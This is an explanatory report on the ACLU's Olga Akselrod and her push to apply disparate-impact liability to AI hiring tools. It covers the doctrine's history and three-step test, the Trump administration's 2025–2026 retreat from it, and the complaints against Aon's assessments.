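# Olga Akselrod and the ACLU on disparate-impact liability as a remedy for AI discrimination

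## How disparate impact works and why Akselrod wants it applied to AI

Disparate-impact liability is a doctrine of American civil rights law that lets people challenge a practice that is neutral on its face but does unjustified harm to a protected group, meaning people who share a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. They do not have to prove that anyone intended the harm. The doctrine grew out of disputes over written tests and diploma requirements in the 1960s and 1970s. Civil rights lawyers now want to use it against automated hiring tools, which score, rank, test or screen job applicants. The federal government has been retreating from the doctrine since April 2025.

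Olga Akselrod is one of the lawyers arguing that disparate-impact liability should apply to AI. She is senior counsel in the Racial Justice Program of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a nonprofit civil rights organization. According to her ACLU biography, she leads its work on algorithmic discrimination in employment and other economic opportunities. She joined in December 2019 after 13 years at the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people.

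### From *Griggs* to the 1991 amendment

Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans employment discrimination, covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Separate statutes cover age and disability, with somewhat different standards. The most familiar violation is disparate treatment, in which an employer intentionally treats people differently because of a protected characteristic, for instance by refusing to interview Black applicants. Under disparate impact, an employer can be liable whatever its intentions, for instance if it gives every applicant the same test and that test excludes far more Black applicants than white ones and measures nothing the job requires.

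The Supreme Court recognized this theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). ReNika Moore, who directs Akselrod's program at the ACLU, described the case in *Navigating Employment Discrimination in AI and Automated Systems* (2023), addressed to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. At Duke Power's plant in North Carolina, Black workers could work only in the "labor department", where the best-paid of them earned less than the lowest-paid white worker. After Congress passed Title VII, the company dropped open segregation and began to require two standardized tests of anyone who wanted to move to a better department. Chiraag Bains, a civil rights lawyer and former Biden White House official, dates the company's requirements in a January 2026 report for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition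 of advocacy groups. Duke Power adopted a high school diploma requirement in 1955, the year after the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation, and introduced the tests on the day Title VII took effect.

The trial court found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court still ruled unanimously for the workers. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that an employer can keep such a practice only if it is a business necessity. A hiring test must therefore be related to job performance, and the evidence showed no such relation for either the diploma requirement or the tests.

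In 1989 the Court narrowed the doctrine in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, a case about an Alaska salmon cannery where the cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and the other staff were mostly white. The Court rejected a claim that rested on that contrast alone and required the workers to identify the specific practice that caused it. It also left them with the burden of persuading the court that the employer's justification failed. Congress shifted that burden in 1991, when it wrote disparate impact into Title VII and made employers prove business necessity, but plaintiffs still have to identify a specific practice.

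In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, the law professors Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) point out that the Supreme Court has refused to read disparate impact into the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause. An applicant rejected by a biased tool that was not meant to discriminate must therefore rely on statutes.

### The three steps

A disparate-impact claim under Title VII has three steps, and supporters and opponents of the doctrine agree on the sequence. The Supreme Court set it out in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case about firefighters' promotions. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that attacks the EEOC's use of the doctrine, gives the same sequence.

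1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer must then prove business necessity: in the words of the statute, that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that meets the employer's need with a smaller disparity.

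The first step is largely statistical. Courts compare the people the employer selected with those who were qualified and available for the job, not with the general population. Bains explains that courts typically look for a disparity so large that chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. Enforcement agencies also use the four-fifths rule, a rough test that flags a group's selection rate if it is below 80% of the most-selected group's rate. Neither passing nor failing this test settles whether there was a violation. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive portions of the Guidelines, with a projected effective date of January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

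### A hypothetical hiring tool

Suppose an employer uses a scoring tool to decide which applicants for a call-center job get an interview. The tool does not use race as an input, but it advances 48 of 80 white applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%).

The ratio of the two rates is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5, well under the four-fifths mark. The gap is also unlikely to be due to chance. The overall rate is 60 out of 120, or 50%, so if the tool favored neither group, the gap between groups of these sizes would have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/80 + 1/40)), or about 0.097. The actual gap of 0.30 is about 3.1 standard errors, above the usual 5% threshold of about 2. Chance would produce a gap this large only about twice in a thousand times. The plaintiff can also identify the score as the practice that causes the gap, so the first step is complete.

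The number of applicants affects whether a gap is statistically significant. If a tool advanced 6 of 10 white applicants and 3 of 10 Black applicants, the ratio would still be 0.5, but the gap would be only 1.3 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. If it advanced 50% of 10,000 white applicants and 48% of 10,000 Black applicants, it would easily pass the four-fifths rule, but the gap would be 2.8 standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance.

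Now the employer has to show that the score has something to do with answering calls well. Employers usually do this through validation, which is evidence that a test or score measures or predicts what the job requires. The Guidelines accept three kinds:

- data showing that scores predict, or correlate with, important parts of the work;
- a test whose content represents the work, such as a typing test for a typist;
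- evidence that the test measures a trait that matters for success in the job.

The call-center employer might compare the scores of people it has already hired with how well they later solved customers' problems. Evidence that the tool picks the kind of people managers used to hire would be much weaker, because those managers' choices may reflect the bias at issue. The amount of proof the law requires is disputed. The Office of Legal Counsel maintains that the employer need only show a rational connection to a valid business purpose.

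Suppose the validation evidence is good, but the plaintiff's expert finds another version of the tool, perhaps one that ignores a single input, that predicts performance equally well. The new version advances 42 of the 80 white applicants (52.5%) and 18 of the 40 Black applicants (45%). The ratio rises to 0.86 and the gap shrinks to 0.8 standard errors. The employer still gets 60 people to interview, who are as likely to do the job well as the original 60. If the employer refuses to switch, it loses at the third step even though it won at the second.

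Such alternatives may be fairly easy to find with software. Bains relies on research into what computer scientists call model multiplicity, which means that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models, and these can differ in how they treat groups. A developer can search among them by adding, dropping or reweighting inputs, which isn't possible with a hiring manager.

In real disputes, the fairer version of a model may be slightly less accurate. The Leadership Conference's *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, the web version of Bains's chapter, gives an example from lending. An independent monitor found that the AI model of Upstart, a loan company, approved Black applicants at lower rates, and it identified less discriminatory versions. Upstart declined to adopt them because accuracy would fall. The monitor judged the loss too small to matter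 in practice and thought a court would require the change. A different statute governs loans, but the same question arises under Title VII. Under *Ricci*, the alternative must be one that "serves the employer's legitimate needs", which leaves room for a trivial loss of accuracy. The Office of Legal Counsel requires the alternative to be equally effective, including in cost, and under that reading Upstart would have the better argument.

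### Akselrod's argument in her own words

Akselrod set out her general view of AI in hiring in five short texts between May 2023 and January 2026, three of them with co-authors. None contains the words "disparate impact", but four use the elements of the doctrine, and one cites *Griggs*.

On May 18, 2023, the EEOC issued guidance, since withdrawn, on assessing "adverse impact", its term for disparate impact, in hiring software. The ACLU (2023) press release also uses the term, though Akselrod's comment in it does not. She said that employers should not use automated tools unless they have tested them robustly and the tools "measure characteristics that are relevant to the job and are not discriminatory". This standard is based on what a tool measures and how it affects applicants, regardless of the employer's motives.

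In *How Artificial Intelligence Might Prevent You From Getting Hired*, published on August 23, 2023, Akselrod and Cody Venzke, a policy lawyer at the ACLU, explain why so many tools might fail. They write that many tools learn from data about an employer's existing workforce and past hiring, so they absorb whatever bias shaped it. The patterns the tools find may also have nothing to do with the work. One resume screener linked success on the job with being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse. The article does not mention disparate impact by name, but its complaint that such traits may not be job-related raises the business-necessity question.

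Akselrod and Venzke ask for more than the doctrine clearly provides when they object that a correlation may have no causal connection with being a good employee. Validation under the Guidelines can rest on correlation with work behavior, without proof of cause. If the lacrosse players did perform better at that company, for whatever reason, an employer could try to defend the screener by citing that correlation. A plaintiff would then have to challenge the quality of the data or propose an alternative at the third step.

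Of the five texts, a May 30, 2024 article by Akselrod and Ricardo Mimbela, an ACLU communications strategist, comes closest to naming the doctrine. They describe AI tools as the latest in a long line of employment tests that can discriminate, and they cite *Griggs* as a case about "bogus tests" that blocked the promotion of Black workers. They say that cognitive ability tests show racial disparities and that personality tests assess traits, such as liveliness and ambition, with no clear tie to a particular job. They add that an employer can face liability even when an outside vendor designed and ran the assessment, and they give the ACLU's complaints against the vendor Aon as an example.

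An article on auditing from November 20, 2023, also implies a disparate-impact standard by calling for results broken down by group and evidence that tools assess relevant skills. Akselrod's latest statement, in a question-and-answer page that the ACLU (2026) published on January 16, does not imply one. She said that banks, employers and government agencies often use AI to make decisions about people without telling them, and that AI "should be held to strict standards when dealing with people's lives". Venzke, rather than Akselrod, gave the assurance on the same page that longstanding federal anti-discrimination laws still apply.

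The explicit ACLU statement comes from Moore, who called *Griggs* the case that established the disparate-impact theory and used it to warn that a new system may look less biased than the old one while masking the same discrimination. Moore thanked Akselrod for help in preparing the testimony, so it is good evidence of the program's position, though the words are Moore's.

Charlotte Burrows, an ally outside the ACLU who chaired the EEOC when it issued the 2023 guidance, makes a similar point in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She writes that under the Civil Rights Act, the one question about any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

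### Why proof of intent fits AI badly

If disparate treatment were the only available claim, the law would not cover most of the problems Akselrod describes. Bains gives the fullest account of why. The argument is his, and he and the publisher take sole responsibility for his report, though he thanks Akselrod and others for comments on it.

Part of the explanation is the training data, the past examples a system learns from. Bains cites a recruiting program that Amazon built from ten years of resumes, most of them from men. The program learned to mark down women's resumes. This could happen without anyone intending it, so a court looking for a person with a discriminatory purpose might find none.

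Proxies cause a similar difficulty. A proxy is information that stands in for a protected characteristic because the two tend to go together. Banks and colleagues give the example of a lender whose model never receives an applicant's race but learns that people who shop at certain stores or live in certain census tracts default more often. Because of residential segregation and unequal wealth, those facts partly reveal race. Removing race from the inputs does not help much, and the model is working as designed. Mimbela and Akselrod argue that personality tests also capture traits closely associated with autism, depression and anxiety, so a test can screen out disabled people without including any questions about a diagnosis.

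Companies also treat their models and data as proprietary, and some models are too complex for their own developers to explain. Bains goes too far in concluding that this makes it impossible to detect whether a model uses protected characteristics. In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026), law professors Kim and Eisler answer that human judgment is just as opaque, and that courts built disparate impact to judge opaque decisions by their outcomes. Someone with access to a model can run it on a set of applications, change one detail and run it again, which is impossible with a manager's intuition.

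Kim and Eisler also argue that the doctrine suits software better than human decision-makers. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together because thousands of managers had exercised discretion in their own ways and no common practice connected their decisions. A scoring model is a single practice that applies the same criteria to everyone. This argument is persuasive for one employer using one configuration, but less so for a product that many employers share, because they may use the same tool in very different ways, as Akselrod and Marissa Gerchick, a data scientist at the ACLU, observe in the auditing article.

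An early ruling in the lawsuit against the hiring-software vendor Workday fits this argument. In 2024, a federal judge dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination for lack of evidence of intent but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. Bains also values these claims because they give plaintiffs access to a company's internal records through discovery, the pretrial exchange of evidence, and those records may show that a model used race or sex after all.

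But applicants have to know they may have been discriminated against before they can sue. Akselrod and Venzke say people often have little or no idea that a tool has scored them, which makes discrimination harder to detect and the law harder to enforce. Disparate impact does not solve this problem. The plaintiff in the hypothetical above knew the selection rates of both groups, but a rejected applicant ordinarily knows only about their own rejection. Kim and Eisler regard this lack of data as the main reason the doctrine has produced so little successful litigation over algorithms, and they call for better access to information before new substantive law.

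### Audits, notice and vetting before use

Akselrod wants other safeguards in addition to liability. In her May 2023 comment, she said employers should vet tools before adopting them, keep evaluating them afterwards, tell workers and applicants about them, and provide a way to appeal. She and Venzke called for independent assessments and for EEOC standards on impact assessments, notice and recourse, backed by enforcement actions. They also supported legislation, including bills that would require employers to disclose the data behind a decision and bills that would add nondiscrimination duties. Akselrod would have employers stop using some tools altogether, including personality assessments and AI-analyzed video interviews.

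Akselrod's most detailed proposals concern audits. She and Gerchick want auditors who are independent of the companies that built or deployed the tool. The audits should use data that reflect how employers actually use the tool, and break results down by race, sex, age and disability and by combinations of these. They compared these proposals with the audits published under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires some employers to publish "bias audits" of automated hiring tools. When they wrote, they could find only around a dozen, although 99% of Fortune 500 companies reportedly used some automated system in hiring. The law did not require figures on disability, age or pregnancy. Several audits lacked data on many candidates, and audits often pooled applicants from several employers, so one company's fair results could hide another's stark disparity.

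They also found that the audits did not examine whether a tool accurately assessed the skills a job needs. A New York audit therefore offers partial evidence for the first step of a disparate-impact case and none on business necessity. A test that measures nothing useful could still show little disparity in the published ratios, and an employer might be able to justify one that shows a lot.

Audits and lawsuits can reinforce each other. Bains argues that the threat of liability gives developers a reason to test for disparities and look for fairer models before anyone is hurt. Published audits would in turn give applicants some of the numbers they need for a claim. In *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, the ACLU's Racial Justice Program likewise calls for mandatory auditing and transparency alongside litigation. Advance notice also helps disabled applicants. An autistic applicant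 who learns beforehand that software will score a personality test can ask for an accommodation or another form of assessment, a choice that a lawsuit after the rejection cannot restore.

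## The legal dispute over the federal retreat since 2025

The federal government retreated first on AI policy and, three months later, on disparate impact. In January 2025, President Donald Trump repealed Joe Biden's executive order on the safe, secure and trustworthy use of AI. He also ordered a review of Biden's memorandum on AI in national security and told the Office of Management and Budget to overhaul its rules on federal agencies' use of AI. Agencies then removed AI guidelines and protections for jobseekers from their websites.

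### What Akselrod and Venzke said was lost

Akselrod and Venzke replied in February 2025 with a second joint article. They wrote that the country was losing protections that covered at least some of the government's own uses of AI, and agency guidance on how private companies could keep their AI within civil rights law. They called the measures modest and described many as basic steps the government should take whenever it tries out a powerful new technology. Agencies were to be open about their tools, appoint officials to oversee them, and test whether the tools worked accurately and followed civil rights law.

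They said that people were already losing out on jobs because software ranked them below equally qualified applicants, and losing benefits or facing fraud accusations because of a system's mistakes. They expected the change to make these harms more common. They also feared that a new order on federal hiring, which told agencies to "integrate modern technology", would mean gamified assessments, automated video interviews and chatbots.

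The article gives no figures for these harms and never mentions disparate impact. Withdrawing guidance may also matter less than the article suggests. Guidance helps employers who want to comply, but withdrawing it did not change Title VII. An employer whose resume screener unjustifiably excluded Black applicants was as liable in February 2025 as in December 2024.

### The April 2025 order

Trump turned to enforcement on April 23, 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14281. The official text, the Federal Register's *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), sets a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Its main instructions are these:

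- All agencies must deprioritize enforcement of statutes and regulations to the extent that they include disparate-impact liability. The order lists Title VII's employment provisions by section number.
- The Attorney General must start repealing or amending disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers programs receiving federal money.
- The Attorney General and the chair of the EEOC had 45 days to review pending investigations and lawsuits that relied on the theory. Agencies had 90 days to review existing consent judgments and permanent injunctions.
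- The Attorney General must also determine whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact laws.

American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out that neither a president nor an agency can repeal a law passed by Congress. The order itself requires agencies to carry it out "consistent with applicable law", and workers can still sue under the disparate-impact provision added to Title VII in 1991. Trump could, however, change the government's enforcement priorities, and the EEOC stopped investigating disparate-impact complaints later that year. This hurts applicants who do not know that software scored them, because an agency can demand records that applicants cannot get.

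Akselrod does not address the order itself in her articles on AI or in a comment on credit rules that she signed in December 2025. Her colleagues Hinger, Mimbela and Morris (2025) gave the ACLU's response to the order in an article published on October 23.

### The racial-balancing objection

The administration's case starts from the rule that the government may not discriminate by race or press private employers to do so on its behalf. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparate-impact liability creates this pressure because employers try to avoid legal risk. Nearly every job requirement produces a disparity for some group, so an employer cannot avoid disparities altogether, and it cannot be sure that a court will accept its justification. The safest course is to equalize outcomes across groups, which means making decisions with race in mind. On this view, the government is responsible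 for the discrimination that its law encourages.

The main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates outperformed the others, then threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that the city had itself discriminated, because it had no strong basis in evidence that it would be liable. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed but warned that the Court was only postponing a conflict between disparate impact and equal protection. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, calls that conflict "primed for resolution" now that the Court has changed.

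In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, made further arguments against disparate-impact liability in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*. The FTC's commissioners argue that disparate-treatment claims already catch companies that hide a discriminatory purpose behind a neutral policy, so disparate impact matters only where there is no evidence of intent. They add that disparities often arise outside the institution blamed for them, and that a finding of discrimination brands people as racists without proof of motive. They also cite the law professor Gail Heriot, who offered $10,000 to the favorite charity of anyone who could show her a job qualification that had mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group, and who reported that she had not had to pay.

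Hinger and colleagues answer by describing the doctrine's three steps and write that statistics are "never the sole facet of inquiry". This is a good reply to the order, in which Trump described disparate impact as creating a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination. The call-center employer in the earlier example could keep its tool despite the large disparity by proving that the scores predict performance, unless a fairer version worked as well.

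But their article does not address the constitutional argument about employers that balance by race to avoid having to defend themselves in court. *Ricci* partly answers that argument, because New Haven lost for discarding test results on the basis of race, so balancing is itself a legal risk. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the city's decision to discard the results anyway shows that the pressure is real. Neither the order nor the opinion includes data on how often employers act as New Haven did.

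The two sides also disagree about what the doctrine is useful for. Hinger and colleagues cite St. Bernard Parish, Louisiana, which was roughly 88% white and restricted housing rentals to blood relatives after Hurricane Katrina. Challengers used disparate impact to overturn the restriction. A rule this arbitrary would probably fail even under the administration's reading. Their passage on "big data" raises a harder problem. Companies now know where people shop, whether they have just married and whether they want products for Black hair, which makes it easier to produce disparities in who sees a job advertisement or a high-risk loan. Some of that targeting is deliberate, and disparate-treatment law covers it, but when a model produces the same pattern without anyone choosing it, there may be no hidden motive for a court to find.

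### What the Supreme Court decided in 2015

Both sides rely on *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, the 2015 case in which the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. Hinger and colleagues quote the Court's explanation that these claims help plaintiffs "counteract unconscious prejudices and disguised animus". The Office of Legal Counsel quotes the limits the Court set on them. Under a "robust causality requirement", plaintiffs must show that a particular policy caused the disparity, and defendants must be allowed to explain the valid interest that the policy serves. The Court also warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions, since defendants might adopt racial quotas to protect themselves.

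The decision is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that disparate-impact liability is "wholly inconsistent with the Constitution". The majority considered the danger of quotas and upheld the doctrine with safeguards. It also treated the doctrine as covering unconscious prejudice, which is unintentional, so liability is not limited to cases where intent is probable. Under the safeguards, a plaintiff cannot win by showing only a gap in outcomes. The case did not concern algorithms, and the Court has not yet extended its reasoning to them.

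### Federal grants and credit

On December 10, 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, which had barred recipients of its funding from using methods that had a discriminatory effect by race, color or national origin. The department has a fairly strong legal argument. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court read the Title VI statute to prohibit only intentional discrimination. It assumed, without deciding, that the regulations were valid, but saw "considerable tension" between them and its earlier decisions. Congress has never added disparate impact to Title VI as it did to Title VII. The department's procedure is easier to criticize because, as Willett notes in *Department of Justice Issues Rule Eliminating Disparate-Impact Liability From Title VI*, it issued the rule without the customary notice-and-comment period.

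The rule took effect on the day of publication. It leaves people with less recourse than the retreat on Title VII does, because *Sandoval* had already barred private lawsuits under these regulations, so only the government could enforce them. If a police department uses a federal grant to buy software that wrongly flags Black residents more often than white ones, the Justice Department will no longer pursue the matter under Title VI unless there is evidence of intentional discrimination.

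The ACLU responded at greater length on credit law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination by lenders, and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, long recognized an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed deleting the test. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2025) and the ACLU opposed the change in a joint comment dated December 15. Akselrod was one of its nine signatories, but it is not clear from her signature how much of the comment she wrote. Unlike her articles on hiring, the comment defends disparate impact by name.

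The comment begins with the barriers women faced before the law passed. Lenders required applicants to have a telephone listing in their own name, although married couples usually listed the husband's name, and they discounted income from part-time work. Few women could have proved that such rules were meant to exclude them. Congressional committee reports from 1976 endorsed the effects test from *Griggs* as a guide to credit cases.

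The two groups then apply *Inclusive Communities* to modern lending. Borrowers rarely see how a lender reached its decision, several companies may be involved, and seemingly neutral models and algorithms may perpetuate past discrimination. The comment cites a finding that lenders in 2019 were 80% more likely to deny home loans to Black applicants than to white applicants with similar finances. That figure covers lending decisions as a whole, so it does not show how much of the gap came from algorithms.

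The groups also address a separate part of the proposal, which would narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit so that it covers only words and images. They point out that a lender can use targeting software to keep an online advertisement away from Black people or women, who then never see any words that might discourage them.

The administration has a strong reply on the effects test, based on the statute's wording. Under *Inclusive Communities*, a law supports disparate-impact claims if its text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to the actor's mindset. Title VII covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status. The credit statute has no comparable phrase and forbids lenders to "discriminate against any applicant" on a protected basis. The FTC, drawing on a second opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, dated June 12, 2026, adds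 that the 1976 reports came two years after Congress enacted those words, and that no appeals court has found that the statute covers disparate impact. Winnie Taylor, whose history of the law the ACLU comment cites repeatedly, supports disparate-impact claims under the statute but concedes that the textual analysis in *Inclusive Communities* does not support them.

The CFPB published its final rule on April 22, 2026. The rule took effect on July 21 and applies to lenders unless a court sets it aside. It is largely unchanged from the proposal, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington on May 27. "The statute did not change," said the Alliance's president, Lisa Rice. The Alliance also warned that the rule would increase the risk from lenders' policies and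 algorithms. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments run until January 12, 2027, and says the Supreme Court may well side with the administration. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed a second suit on October 29, 2026.

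### The June 2026 opinion on Title VII

The ACLU's legal position is much stronger in employment, where Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute. The Office of Legal Counsel therefore attacked the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII rather than the provision itself. Its opinion of June 9, 2026, does not go as far as Trump's order and would keep disparate impact as "an evidentiary tool" for finding practices that are probably intentional discrimination. It draws on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way. The opinion sets a stricter test at each step of a claim, which together would make the call-center case much harder to win.

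The plaintiff must allege facts showing that the tool itself caused the disparity, and must later prove it. Disparities caused by the employer's other practices or by "external factors" do not count. The call-center plaintiff has the selection rates, and the score alone decides who gets an interview, so the claim would probably survive. But if the tool rewards office experience and Black applicants in that city have less of it, the employer could blame the local labor market. A test that accepted this argument would have threatened the claim in *Griggs* too, because Duke Power had not caused the racial gap in high school completion.

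Under the EEOC's Guidelines, an employer whose test has a disparate impact is expected to validate it. According to the opinion, a study linking scores to job performance must meet 34 "essential" documentation requirements, which is an unlawful burden. Under the opinion's approach, aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks would be presumed job-related, and employers would be liable only for practices with no plausible connection to the job. The call-center employer would no longer have to compare scores with how well its staff solve customers' problems. A sensible explanation of why the measured trait might help would probably be enough. The employer whose resume screener favored lacrosse players might even be able to defend that preference by citing teamwork, but the screener's preference for people named Jared would be hard to defend.

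The plaintiff must prove that a proposed alternative is equally effective. If its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer wins. In the example, a fairer version of the tool predicted performance equally well, so the plaintiff might still succeed. But in a real case, the employer's expert would dispute the accuracy figures or point to the cost of switching.

The opinion also makes it risky for an employer to voluntarily adopt the fairer version, which gives interviews to six more Black applicants and six fewer white ones. The Office of Legal Counsel maintains that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. White applicants who lost their interviews could use that argument against the employer. Yet the Office also treats refusing an equally effective alternative as a sign of discrimination. The employer would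 face legal risk either way, the same problem the administration objects to in the EEOC's approach.

For AI, limiting disparate-impact liability to cases where discrimination was probably intentional matters more than any single test. If a model has learned bias from old hiring data, as Akselrod fears, but the employer had a plausible reason to use it, the opinion leaves little basis for a claim.

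The opinion fits the text of Title VII poorly. Employers must show that a practice is "consistent with business necessity", which ordinarily means more than "rational, convenient, or helpful". The requirement of an equally effective alternative comes from *Wards Cove*, which took it from a 1988 opinion that only four justices had joined. Under the 1991 amendment, courts must apply the law on alternatives as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*. The opinion is also difficult to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which the workers won even though the trial court had found no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that this finding was doubtful, given Duke Power's segregated jobs and the date it introduced its tests. That may be a fair criticism of the trial court, but the Supreme Court did not base its ruling on the finding being wrong.

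Courts do not have to follow the opinion. It binds only the EEOC, which requested it, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a commentary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Employers can still face private suits and state-law claims, and the opinion does not address age discrimination. They now have to decide whether to keep testing their hiring tools for disparities. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes that decision as more complicated since the opinion. Employers that stop testing may miss a problem that a private plaintiff later finds.

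### The FTC's August 2026 statement

The FTC voted 2–0 in August 2026 to stop bringing disparate-impact claims under any law. It will still bring disparate-treatment claims against lenders. It also gave up all discrimination claims under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair business practices, and agreed to loosen compliance obligations from earlier settlements with car dealers.

Some advocates of AI regulation had seen promise in Section 5 because it applies to almost the whole economy. In 2020 Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, urged the FTC to use it against discriminatory algorithms. But the statute does not mention discrimination or list any protected groups, and in 2023 a federal court rejected a nearly identical theory from the CFPB. The FTC had used the theory in only a few cases and had never defended it before a judge, so AI enforcement has lost mostly potential future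 cases.

Free Press, an advocacy group, replied that disparate-impact claims help investigators find discrimination by AI tools. In *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, it also objected to a policy the FTC proposed in July 2026, which would treat "ideologically motivated distortions" in AI outputs as deceptive. Free Press fears that the agency could use this policy against developers who correct their models for bias.

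## What complaints and studies show about hiring tools

Real disputes rarely involve numbers as clear as those in the call-center example. Between 2023 and 2026, the ACLU filed complaints with federal and state agencies about three vendors' hiring tools. The complaints relied mostly on the tools' design and on research into similar technology.

### Aon's personality and memory tests

The consulting company Aon sells a personality test called ADEPT-15, which it markets for every kind of job. Applicants see two statements at a time, choose the one they agree with more, and indicate how strongly. An algorithm uses their answers to pick the next pair. Aon then scores applicants on up to 15 traits, such as "Liveliness", "Positivity" and "Awareness" (its version of emotional intelligence).

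In late 2023 the ACLU filed EEOC charges against Aon and an employer on behalf of a biracial, autistic applicant who had taken the test. The ACLU's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), filed with the FTC in May 2024, made the charges public. The applicant recalled the statement "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face". The Autism Spectrum Quotient, a questionnaire that clinicians use to screen for autism, has a statement that expresses nearly the same idea in reverse. The ACLU matched several other test statements to the questionnaire. It also cited a 2019 meta-analysis in which autistic people scored lower on extraversion and openness and higher on neuroticism. Those three traits belong to the personality model behind ten of Aon's 15 traits.

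This makes harm to autistic applicants plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because the ACLU had no ADEPT-15 scores from a group of autistic people, and Aon does not seem to have had any either. In Aon's 166-page technical manual, the ACLU found only one step to prevent disability bias, which was a review of the statements by outside lawyers. The examples from that review concerned words like "seeing" and "hearing". Aon's marketing did mention a case study in which candidates who reported disabilities passed at a similar rate to everyone else, but the rate for disabled people as a whole could be similar even if autistic people passed less often.

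The manual also gives reason to doubt that the scores predict how well someone will do a job, because many of them are unstable. Aon had people take the test twice, two weeks apart, and 10 of the 15 traits had a reliability below 0.7, the minimum Aon advised employers to accept. "Awareness", the trait closest to the autism questionnaires, had a reliability of 0.44.

In Aon's gridChallenge, a game that tests working memory, applicants must remember the positions of shapes while they solve other puzzles. Aon's own study found that Black test-takers scored 0.48 standard deviations below white test-takers on average. The gaps for Hispanic and Asian test-takers were 0.37 and 0.35.

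How much this matters depends on the passing score, as the ACLU acknowledges. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, about 32% of Black test-takers would pass at a cut-off that half of white test-takers pass. The ratio of these pass rates is 0.63, below the four-fifths mark. If only the top tenth of white test-takers pass, the ratio drops to about 0.39. If 90% of them pass, it is 0.88, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. An employer may therefore have no disparate-impact case to answer if it uses gridChallenge to remove only the weakest scorers, but it probably does if it uses the test to pick a short list.

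The ACLU's third target, vidAssess-AI, transcribes recorded interviews and looks for phrases it links to the ADEPT-15 traits. One of its developers wrote that it used IBM's speech recognition. Independent researchers found in 2020 that an IBM system made about twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers, though the ACLU did not know whether Aon used the same version.

Aon, by contrast, marketed the tests as "bias-free" and told candidates there was "no possibility of bias". Cullen (2024) reported in *Advocates Say Workplace AI Vendors 'Ignore' Disability Bias* that both the EEOC and the FTC were investigating. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, predicted in *AI Hiring Tools Under Attack* (2024) that the EEOC charge would lead to a federal lawsuit.

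On December 3, 2025, Dustin Jones sued Aon and MarketStar, a sales outsourcing company, in federal court in Illinois. His *Class Action Complaint* (2025), signed by Roderick Cooks of the law firm Winston Cooks, describes a November 2023 EEOC charge that ended in a dismissal and a notice of his right to sue. Jones seems to be the ACLU's client, because his background and the tests he took match the ACLU's description. However, the ACLU had not publicly named the employer, according to its *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024), and none of its lawyers signed the suit.

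Jones reports that Aon tested gridChallenge on 350 people in 2018 and a similar memory test, GAME, on about 8,000 people in 2016. Both showed a gap of roughly half a standard deviation between Black and white test-takers, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance in the smaller sample.

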